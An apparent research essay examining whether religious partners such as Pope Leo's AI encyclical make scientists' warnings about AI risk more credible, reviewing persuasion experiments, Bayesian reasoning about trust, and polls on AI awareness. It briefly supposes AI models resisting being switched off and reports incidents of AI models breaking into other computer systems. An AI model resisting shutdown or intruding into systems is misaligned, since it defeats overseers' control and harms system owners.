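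People could see a church as either a friend or a distant organisation. A parish priest who has baptised somebody's children may be more like a friend, while a national bishops' conference may seem like just another distant organisation. If so, a local partner is most likely to help a scientist, and a study of famous platforms would probably miss the effect.

### A climate scientist at evangelical colleges

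The closest studies of whether trust carries over to a scientist are about climate change. Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist at Texas Tech University, is an evangelical Christian, and most American evangelicals reject human-caused global warming. For *Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs* (2017), Webb and Doug Hayhoe, who is her father, surveyed 88 students at an evangelical college before and after one of her lectures.

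Skeptical Science's *Study* describes students at Houghton College in New York State. About half were conservatives and Republicans, and 63% identified as evangelicals. One group attended the lecture, another watched a recording, and a third watched a recording that left out the material addressing common misconceptions. The lectures lasted 33 to 53 minutes, including about six minutes on ethics based on theology.

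Afterwards, 48% of the students were more convinced that the world is warming and 39% were more convinced that humans are the cause. About half (52%) were more worried, and 67% expected more harm. Most of the others gave the same answers as before. The three versions of the lecture worked about equally well.

This is a strong response to a single lecture, but it is not evidence that shared faith produced it. All three groups heard the same evangelical scientist at the same evangelical college, and no group answered the survey twice without hearing a lecture.

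In a follow-up study, *Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change* (2019), Hayhoe and colleagues showed a recorded lecture to students at Houghton, Dallas Baptist University in Texas and Tyndale University College in Canada. Some students saw a version that put the science in a Christian framework, and others saw a shorter version with only the science. The Dallas Baptist students were the most politically conservative of the three groups. The share of them who thought the world was warming rose from 51% to 87%, according to Physics World's *Evangelical source changes evangelical minds on climate* (2019).

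The Dallas Baptist students took the survey again a month later, and most of the gains were still statistically significant. None of the tests of talks, articles and videos about AI risk reported such a follow-up, so this is useful evidence that the effect of one lecture can last a month.

Removing the Christian framework made no difference, except on a question about Christian responsibility. Doug Hayhoe concludes that an equally gifted scientist who is not known as an evangelical may do just as well if an evangelical community "implicitly" validates the talk by hosting it. His reasoning would also apply to an atheist AI researcher, such as Chris Olah, speaking at the Vatican.

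The study did not test whether a trusted partner makes a scientist more believable, though that is a reasonable guess. All the students saw the lecture through an evangelical college, so nobody knows how they would have responded to the same video from a state university. If they would have changed their minds just as much, the host made no difference. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the students had not heard the evidence before and Katharine Hayhoe explains it well.

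AI researchers also disagree far more about the risk of extinction from AI than climate scientists do about the cause of global warming, so a student who trusts one AI researcher learns much less about what the others think.

### Francis Collins and Richard Dawkins

Scheitle and Ecklund (2017), in *The influence of science popularizers on the public's view of religion*, ran an experiment inside a national survey of 10,241 American adults. Some participants read a short description of Francis Collins, a geneticist who directed the Human Genome Project. It called him an outspoken Christian who believes that science and religion are compatible. Others read about Richard Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist and outspoken atheist who thinks that science and religion conflict. A comparison group read neither description.

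Everyone then chose the description closest to their own view: science and religion collaborate, they are independent, they conflict and science is right, or they conflict and religion is right. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo reports the results in an article carried by NHPR. Among people who had not heard of Collins, 49.8% of those who read about him chose collaboration, compared with 35.3% of those who did not. Among people who had not heard of Dawkins, 12.4% of those who read about him sided with science in a conflict, compared with 10.7% of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

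A university press release, *How 'science popularizers' influence public opinion on religion* (2015), says that reading about Collins made people "15 percent more likely" to take his view. The share of people who took it actually rose by nearly 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about 41%.

Scheitle and Ecklund offer several explanations. Americans tend to distrust atheists, and people listen more readily to someone like themselves, which for most Americans means a Christian. PsyPost reports that they also suggest Collins surprised people, while most already assumed that scientists like Dawkins exist. Lombrozo points out that Collins may have challenged the idea that science and religion conflict just by being both a scientist and a Christian. In that case, readers would have had a good reason to change their minds whether or not they trusted him.

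The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it changed the speaker and the message together. Testing the effect of the speaker alone would require both men to make the same claim.

Lombrozo's explanation also limits what we can infer about AI from the result. An AI researcher who shares a platform with a pope shows that technologists and clergy can talk to each other, just as Collins shows that a scientist can be devout. But appearing together is not evidence about whether an AI system could escape human control. If surprise caused the result, joint appearances might have some of the same effect at first and lose it as they become common.

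### Changing only the messenger

Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) tested whether a messenger affects credibility by keeping the words the same and changing only the source. In their experiment, described in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), 10,195 people in 24 countries rated obscure, pseudo-profound statements attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. People found the same words more credible coming from the physicist, which the researchers called the "Einstein effect".

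This is some evidence against the idea that scientists need religious leaders to make them believable. It also suggests that credibility doesn't guarantee understanding, since the statements were meaningless.

The closest experiment of this kind on AI is about AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four texts. Each text described either the environmental benefits or the environmental harms of AI, and came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

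Whether the text was positive or negative mattered far more than whether it came from a scientist or a journalist. Compared with the control group, the positive text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from a journalist. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the source made a significant difference to only one, people's interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge.

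But the two messengers differed little, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings. Readers who trusted scientists could believe both versions for the same reason. A bishop and an AI company's chief executive differ much more in what they know and what they want.

No published experiment appears to vary the messenger on catastrophic AI risk while keeping the message the same. Some studies come close. The Existential Risk Observatory's first test included a video of Elon Musk and a CNN item about Stephen Hawking, both listed in *Paper Summary*, but the two differed in content as well as speaker. In the Engagious focus groups, the message also changed along with the messenger.

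The missing experiment would be inexpensive to run. Researchers could film one explanation of how people might lose control of AI, then randomly assign viewers to be told that the speaker works at a university or at an AI company. Half of each group would also see a religious or civic leader introduce the speaker. Afterwards, viewers would say how far they believed the speaker, explain the argument in their own words and rate their trust in the leader's institution, since introducing the speaker could damage that trust.

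### Telling people that scientists agree

A single speaker may be less persuasive than news that most scientists share the speaker's view. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) tested this idea in two experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance. It used the "gateway belief" model, in which learning that scientists agree changes people's other beliefs and feelings.

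The messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it, but only indirectly. People who saw them perceived more agreement among scientists, which was linked to more favourable beliefs and more hope, and these were linked to support. The indirect effect through beliefs was stronger among people who thought scientists were poor at working together, while the one through hope was stronger among people who thought they were good at it. This is weaker evidence than a direct effect would be, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw a message but not who became hopeful, so something else may connect hope with support.

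Research on climate change gives a better idea of the size of such effects. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* covered 10,527 people. A message about the scientific consensus made people's estimates of scientists' agreement more accurate by about half a standard deviation, a substantial change. Their own beliefs about climate change moved by only 0.06 to 0.10 of a standard deviation and their worry by about 0.05, both very small changes. The message did not directly increase support for public action.

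People can evidently learn what scientists think without adopting it themselves. Knowing what scientists think is part of understanding AI risk, even if a campaigner would be disappointed that people weren't persuaded. The message about the climate consensus also worked better among people with less trust in climate scientists, who tended to know less about the consensus beforehand. If the same is true of AI, distrust is less of a barrier than the argument for trusted partners implies.

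One reason for that may be that such messages also affect what people think of the scientists. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), which describes an experiment with 2,545 Americans, proposes that people who hear of a consensus learn about climate scientists' own traits as well as about the climate.

A speaker on AI risk cannot use this method directly, because the 2026 experiments were about socially beneficial AI and AI researchers have no consensus on the probability of catastrophe. An honest speaker would have to say that many researchers take the danger seriously but disagree widely about its size. That message may not persuade people as well as "scientists agree" does.

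Sustainability Online's *US consumers more likely to support environmental issues when backed by scientists* reports on another study, in which Americans saw scientists and ordinary citizens endorse climate solutions together. They were willing to act on the joint advice, for example by donating to a non-profit, and opposition from powerful institutions did not necessarily deter them. This is encouraging for alliances that want action, but the study concerned citizens rather than churches, and people can donate without understanding the science.

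### How far should a listener move?

Even if a trusted partner does make people more likely to believe a scientist, they might trust the scientist's claims too much. Probability theory gives a way to work out how much listeners should change their beliefs.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that future AI models will resist being switched off. A scientist then says publicly that they will. The listener thinks the scientist is three times as likely to say this if the claim is true as if it is false.

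Suppose that of 1,000 claims like this one, 100 are true and 900 are false. The scientist supports 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, which makes 60 true claims and 180 false ones. Since 60 of those 240 claims are true, the listener should now give this claim a 25% chance of being true.

Now a second scientist, who is equally reliable and has studied the question independently, supports the same claim. Of the 240 remaining claims, the second scientist would support 36 of the 60 true ones and 36 of the 180 false ones. Half of those 72 claims are true, so the listener should now put the probability that the claim is true at 50%.

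The calculation is shorter with odds. The listener starts at 1 to 9. The first scientist triples the odds, making them 3 to 9, and the second triples them again, making them 9 to 9.

A bishop who simply repeats the first scientist, by contrast, would have repeated all 240 claims, true or false. Since 60 of those claims are true, the listener should still give the claim a 25% chance of being true. The same applies if a thousand parish priests then repeat the bishop.

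A listener who hears the warning from a scientist, a bishop and a newspaper can easily count them as three independent sources. Their odds for the claim then rise to 27 to 9, or 75%, when the evidence justifies only 25%. A joint appearance that persuades people in this way makes their beliefs less reasonable, even if the claim is true.

But independence is a matter of degree. Suppose the bishop asks outside computer scientists before speaking, and as a result repeats 90% of the scientist's true claims but only 60% of the false ones. That leaves 54 true claims and 108 false ones, so the listener's confidence in a repeated claim should rise from 25% to 33%. A church with good advisers of its own can therefore add some evidence on technical facts, though less than a second independent scientist would.

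### What a bishop can add

Although a bishop's main contribution isn't technical, an institution such as a church can vouch for a speaker's honesty, and this can properly affect what people believe about AI.

Suppose the listener thinks the scientist is equally likely to be honest or to be there to promote a company. An honest scientist behaves as before, but a promoter would make the claim 60% of the time whether or not it was true. The expected number of false claims that the speaker would support then rises from 180 to 360, while the number of true ones stays at 60. The listener's confidence in the claim should therefore rise from 10% to only about 14%.

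If the bishop then gives the listener good reason to be 90% sure that the scientist is honest, the expected number of false claims falls to 216, and the listener's estimate should rise to about 22%. The bishop can do this without knowing anything about AI. But vouching can't raise the estimate above 25%, which is where it would be if the listener trusted the scientist completely, because it adds nothing to the scientist's evidence.

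A bishop's endorsement can make a scientist more believable only if the bishop knows something about the scientist that the audience doesn't. Years of private meetings might provide that knowledge, especially if the scientist has admitted mistakes or given answers that hurt their company, but an invitation arranged between two press offices would not. The institution must also be willing to turn people down, because if it endorses every speaker, the audience can't learn anything about a particular speaker from the endorsement.

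An institution can also speak with its own authority on values. A listener might think there is a 2% chance of disaster and see no need for new laws. If a bishop argues that no company has the right to impose even that risk on people who have not agreed to it, the listener may come to support regulation while still putting the risk at 2%. The bishop doesn't need a computer scientist to make this argument. Catholics may give it extra weight because it comes from a bishop, and everyone else can judge it on its merits.

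Listeners may confuse moral authority with technical authority. Someone who defers to a bishop about what people owe one another may also defer to the bishop about what AI will be able to do in five years. The pope's statement in May that the Church has no technical answers was a sensible precaution. A scientist appearing with a bishop could likewise say they have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable.

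### Speakers who work for AI companies

How much a speaker's commercial interest should affect people's trust in a technical claim depends on what the company wants them to believe. A company will usually call its model safe whether or not it is. If it would do so 95% of the time when the model is safe and 90% when it is not, a listener who thought the model was 50% likely to be safe should raise that estimate only to about 51% after hearing the claim.

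A warning from the same company looks more credible because it seems to go against the company's interest, but it can also advertise how powerful the product is or support rules that large companies can afford and smaller rivals can't. Audiences differ in how they take such warnings, as liberals and conservatives did in the Engagious focus groups. A specific admission that outsiders can check, such as a report of what a model did on a particular date, deserves more weight than a general statement of concern from the same person.

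Commercial interest can also undermine the vouching. A church may value its access to a company or enjoy the attention that a famous guest brings. If it would vouch for the speaker anyway to keep that relationship, listeners learn nothing from its endorsement. Clergy who learn about AI mainly from one company's staff may be sincere and still be much closer to the bishop who repeats what the scientist says than to the one who takes outside advice.

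An AI company's approval does less to weaken the bishop's moral argument, because it doesn't make a claim about what people owe one another false. But the company can still influence which moral questions come up. None of the three questions Olah put to the Church in May was whether companies such as Anthropic should be building more powerful models at all.

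## Whether the effect reaches people who were not in the room

The Vatican hall where Pope Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas* holds only about 380 people. If the launch taught the public anything about AI risk, it must have done so mostly through clips, sermons and conversations with friends.

### How far the encyclical travelled

The pope's letter spread widely online. Two days after the launch, New Lines Magazine's *The Surprising Reach of Pope Leo's New Doctrine on AI* (2026) reported that one of the pope's posts on X had more than 21 million views. Another post, on 29 May, quickly reached 13 million, according to Zeale News' *Pope Leo's social media post about AI goes viral* (2026). His posts usually get several hundred thousand. AP's *'Love My Woke Pope'* (2026) describes an Instagram video, viewed more than 3 million times, in which Isabel Thurston, a comedian from Boston, studies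 a printed copy of the letter with a friend over margaritas.

View counts are a poor guide to how many people learned something, because one person can view a post several times and many people scroll past without reading. Even if each of the 21 million views had come from a different Catholic, that would be only 1.5% of the world's Catholics.

The content of the posts matters more. The 29 May post was a passage from the encyclical saying that AI differs from people because it has no body, feels no joy or pain, has no conscience and does not understand what it produces. The passage does not mention unemployment, weapons, discrimination or loss of control. It could even make loss of control harder to take seriously. Chess programs beat people without feeling anything, but a reader might conclude from the passage that a system which understands nothing could never outwit anyone.

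According to de Souza's *The Calculated Spectacle Behind Magnifica Humanitas*, the clip that broadcasters showed most often was of Leo saying that AI needed to be "disarmed". The clip was at least about danger, though "disarmed" is easy to misunderstand.

People also changed the message as they passed it on. *Inside the Launch of 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (National Catholic Register, 2026) reports that some listeners misheard the pope's offer to "walk together" with Olah as "work together", which led to jokes that Leo was joining Anthropic as an "angel investor". One viral post quoted by AP praised the pope for calling AI "an affront to God", but Leo had written that technology is not "inherently evil" (quoted in Poplava, *What Catholics Have Told Us About AI*, 2026).

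The full text is about 42,300 words long and takes around three hours to read. The Vatican gave reporters five and a half hours to read it and write about it. Many bishops received only brief summaries beforehand, some of them cartoon-style infographics. The launch also fell on a public holiday in the United States, and reporters could not publish until 5:30 a.m. Eastern time. The National Catholic Register points out that this took some pressure off reporters writing for Americans, since few of their readers would be awake.

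News organisations turned to Catholic academics to explain the encyclical. Catholic University of America's *Unpacking Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* lists some of the university's staff who did so. NBC News, the BBC and The Washington Post all quoted one of them, Charles Camosy, the bioethicist who now advises the US bishops' task force. Camosy had also attended Anthropic's meetings with Christian scholars, so one of the small circle of people who advise both churches and companies also helped to interpret the encyclical for the public.

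Nobody appears to have counted how many priests have preached about AI. The best guide is the response to Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment, *Laudato Si'*, published in June 2015. That autumn, 18% of American Catholics said they had heard at least a little discussion in church of the pope's views on global warming, while 56% had come across those views in the media, according to Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* (2015). If the same is true of AI, more parishioners hear the pope's views on it through the media than in church.

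Some people will have missed the news. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo is very popular, though partisan polarization is growing, survey finds* (2026) reports on a Pew survey that began the day after Leo's launch. In that survey, 9% of American Catholics said they had never heard of Leo, who had been pope for a year.

Three months after the encyclical's release, McLellan (2026), in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, described growing interest in it among technology leaders and policymakers. They could change products or laws in ways that affect everybody, but this would not necessarily improve public understanding of AI.

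### What the polls measured

The poll that journalists could most easily read as a verdict on the encyclical was a YouGov and Economist survey of 1,604 American adults, conducted from 29 May to 1 June. The questionnaire (YouGov, 2026) included five statements about AI that YouGov had adapted from remarks by well-known people, without naming those people to respondents.

| Statement, shortened | Adapted from | Agree | Disagree |
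|---|---|---|---|
| AI feels no joy or pain and does not know what love or work mean | Pope Leo XIV | 83% | 7% |
| We can embrace AI to relieve suffering if we keep our capacity for relationship and love | Pope Leo XIV | 61% | 22% |
| AI will make possible things we cannot yet imagine | Sundar Pichai, Google | 65% | 21% |
| AI will change jobs much as earlier tools did | Sam Altman, OpenAI | 54% | 30% |
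| If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone will die | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 22% | 50% |

*Poll*, an OSV News article (Scanlon, 2026), reported the first two results as agreement with the pope, and for the first it quoted a longer passage from the encyclical than respondents had seen. But respondents agreed with a sentence, which many of them had probably believed for years. More people agreed with Pichai than with Leo's second statement, and that doesn't show that Pichai had persuaded two-thirds of the country.

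Leaving out the names did let YouGov compare reactions to the ideas themselves. In its *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect the economy negatively than positively* (2026), people who like Leo and people who dislike him agreed with his statements at similar rates. The pollsters suggest that his ideas on AI are less polarising than other parts of his papacy. That is reasonable, but people might have split if they had known the ideas were his. YouGov could have tested this by showing his name to a randomly chosen half of the sample.

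One question in the poll allows a rough comparison over time. After the encyclical, 65% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. On a similar question from 9 to 11 May, two weeks before the launch, 71% said so. The margin of error was 3.5 points for the later poll, and if the earlier poll's was about the same, the margin for the difference is about 5 points. The fall of 6 points is therefore slightly more than chance would usually produce, but a change in the wording could account for it. A 6-point change in either direction would not be enough to conclude that the pope had influenced public opinion.

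Other polls show that many people agreed with parts of the encyclical before it was published. In April 2026, the Elon University Poll found that far more North Carolinians opposed hypothetical data centres than supported them, and that many wanted to limit AI in schools. *Pope's AI warnings match Americans' responses* (Weirton Daily Times, 2026) quotes the poll's director, Jason Husser, as saying that parts of the encyclical resonate with "many, but far from all" American adults.

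A survey of 1,500 Americans in March 2026, about 315 of them Catholic, has the same limitation. ACS Technologies' *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) reported in June that many Catholics "already share" the pope's conviction that AI should serve people. If they already shared it in March, a letter published in May can't be the reason. The survey asked which uses of AI are acceptable in a parish and who is most likely to lie, but not about AI risk. Respondents thought politicians, lawyers and news anchors were more likely to lie than AI. ACS Technologies also sells church-management software with an AI function, so it benefits if parishes feel comfortable with the technology.

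A recent survey of nearly 5,000 Americans may be a better starting point. Brandon Vaidyanathan, a sociologist at the Catholic University of America, conducted it through Gallup and included several questions on AI. If the interviews ended before 25 May, asking the same people again could show how their views have changed. So far, no pollster appears to have published results from asking Catholics and others the same questions about AI before and after the encyclical. Nor does anyone appear to have compared people who read the encyclical with similar people who did not.

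### How large a shift could a poll detect?

Even a well-designed poll could easily miss a real effect. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people before an encyclical and a different 1,000 afterwards. Each time, 200 are Catholic, and about 60% of both Catholics and others are worried about AI. The pollster compares the change among Catholics with the change among everyone else, which is called the difference-in-differences.

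That calculation uses four percentages, each uncertain because it comes from a sample. The variance of each percentage, which measures this uncertainty, is the share of people who are worried times the share who are not, divided by the number interviewed.

- Catholics, in each survey: 0.6 × 0.4 / 200 = 0.0012
- Everyone else, in each survey: 0.6 × 0.4 / 800 = 0.0003
- All four percentages together: 2 × (0.0012 + 0.0003) = 0.003

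The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is the square root of 0.003, or about 5.5 points. Researchers usually treat a result as significant only if it is at least about two standard errors from zero, or about 11 points here.

If the encyclical really moved Catholics 11 points more than other people, this pair of surveys would detect the effect only about half the time. If the true figure were 5 points, they would detect it about 15% of the time.

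Five points would be a lot for one document. If 30% of Catholics heard its argument and one in ten of those became worried as a result, the share of worried Catholics would rise by only 3 points.

Interviewing the same people twice would give a more precise estimate of the change, because most people answer similarly each time and the differences between people largely cancel out. If the correlation between first and second answers were 0.7, the standard error would fall from 5.5 points to about 3.

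The other solution is a much larger sample, which Pew had. In summer 2025 it polled 9,916 American adults, including 1,849 Catholics, according to National Catholic Reporter's *Most US Catholics approve of Pope Leo, know little about him*. The survey for Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026), which began the day after the launch, covered 9,750 adults, including 1,848 Catholics. By the formula above, two surveys of that size would detect a 5-point shift about 80% of the time. In practice the chance would be closer to half, because Pew weights its samples to match the population, which makes the results less precise. But Pew asked about Leo and Donald Trump. Asking the same question about AI in both surveys would have produced better evidence of the encyclical's effect than any of the polls above.

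The encyclical also reached people outside the Church, so comparing Catholics with everyone else would underestimate its effect, however large the sample. AP quotes a meme account with over 3 million followers that captioned its video "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)". If the letter raised worry by 6 points among Catholics and 4 points among everyone else, the difference between the groups would be only 2 points.

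### Pope Francis and the climate

Researchers were better prepared for *Laudato Si'*, in which Francis presented action on climate change as a moral duty. For George Mason University's *The Francis Effect* (2015), Edward Maibach and colleagues surveyed the same American adults (905, according to Commonweal) before and after the encyclical came out. The first survey ended on 10 March and the second began on 30 September, after Francis had visited the United States, as the National Catholic Reporter notes.

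Between the surveys, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening rose from 62% to 66%. Among Catholics it rose from 64% to 74%, according to Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect*. The share of Catholics who were certain it was happening rose from 31% to 44%, Religion News Service reports. Maibach and colleagues concluded that the pope's teachings had contributed to greater public engagement with the subject.

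These figures are encouraging, and the larger rise among Catholics is what we would expect if the pope was responsible. But the number of Catholics must have been small. If they made up a fifth of the panel, there were about 180 of them, and everyone else's belief rose by about 2.5 points, about 7.5 points less than theirs. Assuming again a correlation of 0.7 between people's two answers, that difference is about two and a half standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out.

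The seven months between the surveys are a bigger problem. They included the encyclical, the American visit, a speech to the United Nations and a summer of weather and other news. In its headline, Quartz nevertheless credits "one speech" with a shift of 10 to 20 points.

Half of Catholics and two-thirds of all Americans said Pope Francis had not affected their views about global warming, the National Catholic Reporter reports. Only 4% of Catholics said their views had changed in the past year. People often forget their earlier opinions, so they may have underestimated the change. But the gap between 4% and a 10-point rise is a reason to be cautious about both figures.

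*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) reports less encouraging results from telephone interviews with 1,381 people in the week before the release of the Pope's encyclical on climate change and another 1,374 two weeks after it. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who had not, but conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than conservatives who had not. The researchers conclude that conservative Catholics' political identities and group norms "override their deference to religious authority" on this subject (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Pope's encyclical did not rally broad support for climate change*).

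Both sets of findings could be right, because an average can rise while groups move apart. If concern rose by 10 points among liberals and fell by 4 among an equal number of conservatives, the average would rise by 3 points. The two teams also measured over different periods, and people may react differently in the first two weeks than after several months that included a papal visit.

There is also reason to doubt that the encyclical caused the polarisation. People who had heard of it probably followed the news more closely than those who had not, and Americans who follow politics tend to hold views closer to their own party's line. Well-informed liberals and conservatives might therefore have been just as far apart if Francis had written about something else. Comparing people who had heard of the encyclical with those who hadn't can't rule this out.

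A later study by Landrum and colleagues partly addresses this problem by surveying the same people before and after the release. Hearing about the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was. Their response depended on whether they found Francis credible on the subject. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017) reports that liberal views strengthened his credibility and conservative views weakened it, and that people accepted or rejected the message accordingly.

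People can also object to the messenger without rejecting the science. Brookings' *The Francis effect on the greenhouse effect* describes a survey in which 21% of Americans opposed the pope's call for action on climate change. About half of them doubted that climate change exists, while the rest accepted it but thought religious leaders should not discuss the environment. The pope's encyclical appeared to have only a slight effect on whether Americans believed in climate change.

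Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States*, distinguish two ways an encyclical could change opinion, by changing what people believe about the world or by making them see the subject as a moral one. There is some evidence for the second. In May 2016, eleven months after *Laudato Si'*, Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues surveyed 1,212 American adults and showed half of them a photograph of Pope Francis. Those who saw it were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue, and the shift was especially strong among Republicans, according to Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict*. The photograph evidently reminded many people of a connection they had already made between the pope and climate change.

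Seeing AI as a moral question may be valuable, and it is probably what Leo most wanted. But the studies of *Laudato Si'* offer much less reason to expect an encyclical to teach people how an AI system could cause harm.

An encyclical on AI could divide people politically. Leo began with an advantage over Francis, since American views on AI are less partisan than views on climate change were in 2015. In YouGov's poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. But Leo is in a public quarrel with President Trump. Pew Research Center found that 51% of American Catholics thought Trump had been too critical of Leo, while 19% thought Leo had been too critical of the Trump administration. If people associate AI regulation with the pope's side of that quarrel, some conservatives may turn against it, as some seem to have done over climate change.

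### Teaching a whole city

From September 1947 to March 1948, civic groups ran a campaign to teach the people of Cincinnati, Ohio, about the United Nations. Shirley Star and Helen MacGill Hughes described the results in *Report on an Educational Campaign* (1950).

The organisers worked through schools, churches, clubs and parent-teacher associations. They handed out almost 60,000 pieces of literature, and local radio broadcast facts about the United Nations up to 150 times a week. The campaign would have been much harder for Cincinnati residents to avoid than *Magnifica Humanitas* was for most Americans.

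Interviewers surveyed residents before and after. At the start, 30% could not say what the United Nations was for, and six months later the figure was 28%. With about 750 people in each survey, chance alone could easily produce a 2-point change. But unlike the imaginary poll of Catholics, these surveys were precise enough that a 10-point fall would almost certainly have shown up.

Star and Hughes found that the campaign mostly reached people who were already interested in the United Nations and knew something about it. The slogan linking peace with the United Nations was everywhere, but one woman who remembered hearing it over and over had never found out what it meant. People could easily hear "Disarm AI" many times, too, without learning what it means.

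AI may be easier to teach than the United Nations was. Many people now use AI at work or see their children use it for homework, so they have more reason to pay attention to it than people in Ohio had to an organisation remote from their daily lives. The Cincinnati study also had no comparison city, and worsening relations between the United States and the Soviet Union may have discouraged people from learning about an organisation for world peace. Still, the campaign is a strong warning against treating the number of leaflets, broadcasts or views as evidence of learning.

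### More people name AI as a cause of extinction

Awareness of existential risk from AI has risen a great deal. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, the advocacy group that tested articles and videos about extinction, has asked Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Each survey recruits about 300 participants through the online platform Prolific. The group counts people as aware if they name AI, "robots" or "computers", but not if they write only "technology".

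The figures come from Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. It does not give margins of error, so the ones below are calculated with the standard formula for a random sample of 300.

| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 points |
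| By late August 2026 | 34% | ±5 points |

The overall rise is far too big to be chance. The most recent increase, 10 points, is probably real, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The Observatory's view that awareness is now rising faster is less certain. Awareness rose by about 5 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025, and given that range, the rise since then could be anywhere from no faster to several times as fast.

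These margins cover only random sampling error. Prolific's paid respondents spend time online and may hear more about AI than other Americans do, so the surveys may not justify the phrase "34% of the US public". Otto, who writes up the surveys, calls the method rough and admits that some participants do not take every question seriously. The trend is more reliable than any single figure, provided Prolific's users have not changed much since 2022.

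Otto suspects that the latest rise came from faster AI progress and from a "rogue AI summer" that attracted a lot of media attention. That seems plausible, given the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other computer systems. Using AI products could also have contributed, because someone who watches a chatbot do a day's work may find a dangerous AI easier to imagine. Campaigners were active too, and thousands of news stories covered all of this.

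The encyclical and the Castel Gandolfo assembly on AI and nuclear war both fell in the same period, so either could have played a part. But 17 of the 27 points that awareness has gained since 2022 came before Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*. His most widely viewed statements about AI were also not about extinction, whereas the incidents involved AI systems doing things their developers did not want.

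With one survey in December and another the following summer, nobody can separate these causes. Weekly surveys would help, because a jump in the last week of May would point to the encyclical and a jump after an incident would point to the incident. Asking people what they had recently heard about AI, and where, would also help.

The Observatory could learn more by asking the people who name AI to explain how it might cause extinction. Somebody who writes "robots" because of *Terminator* now counts the same as somebody who can explain why an AI system might resist being switched off.
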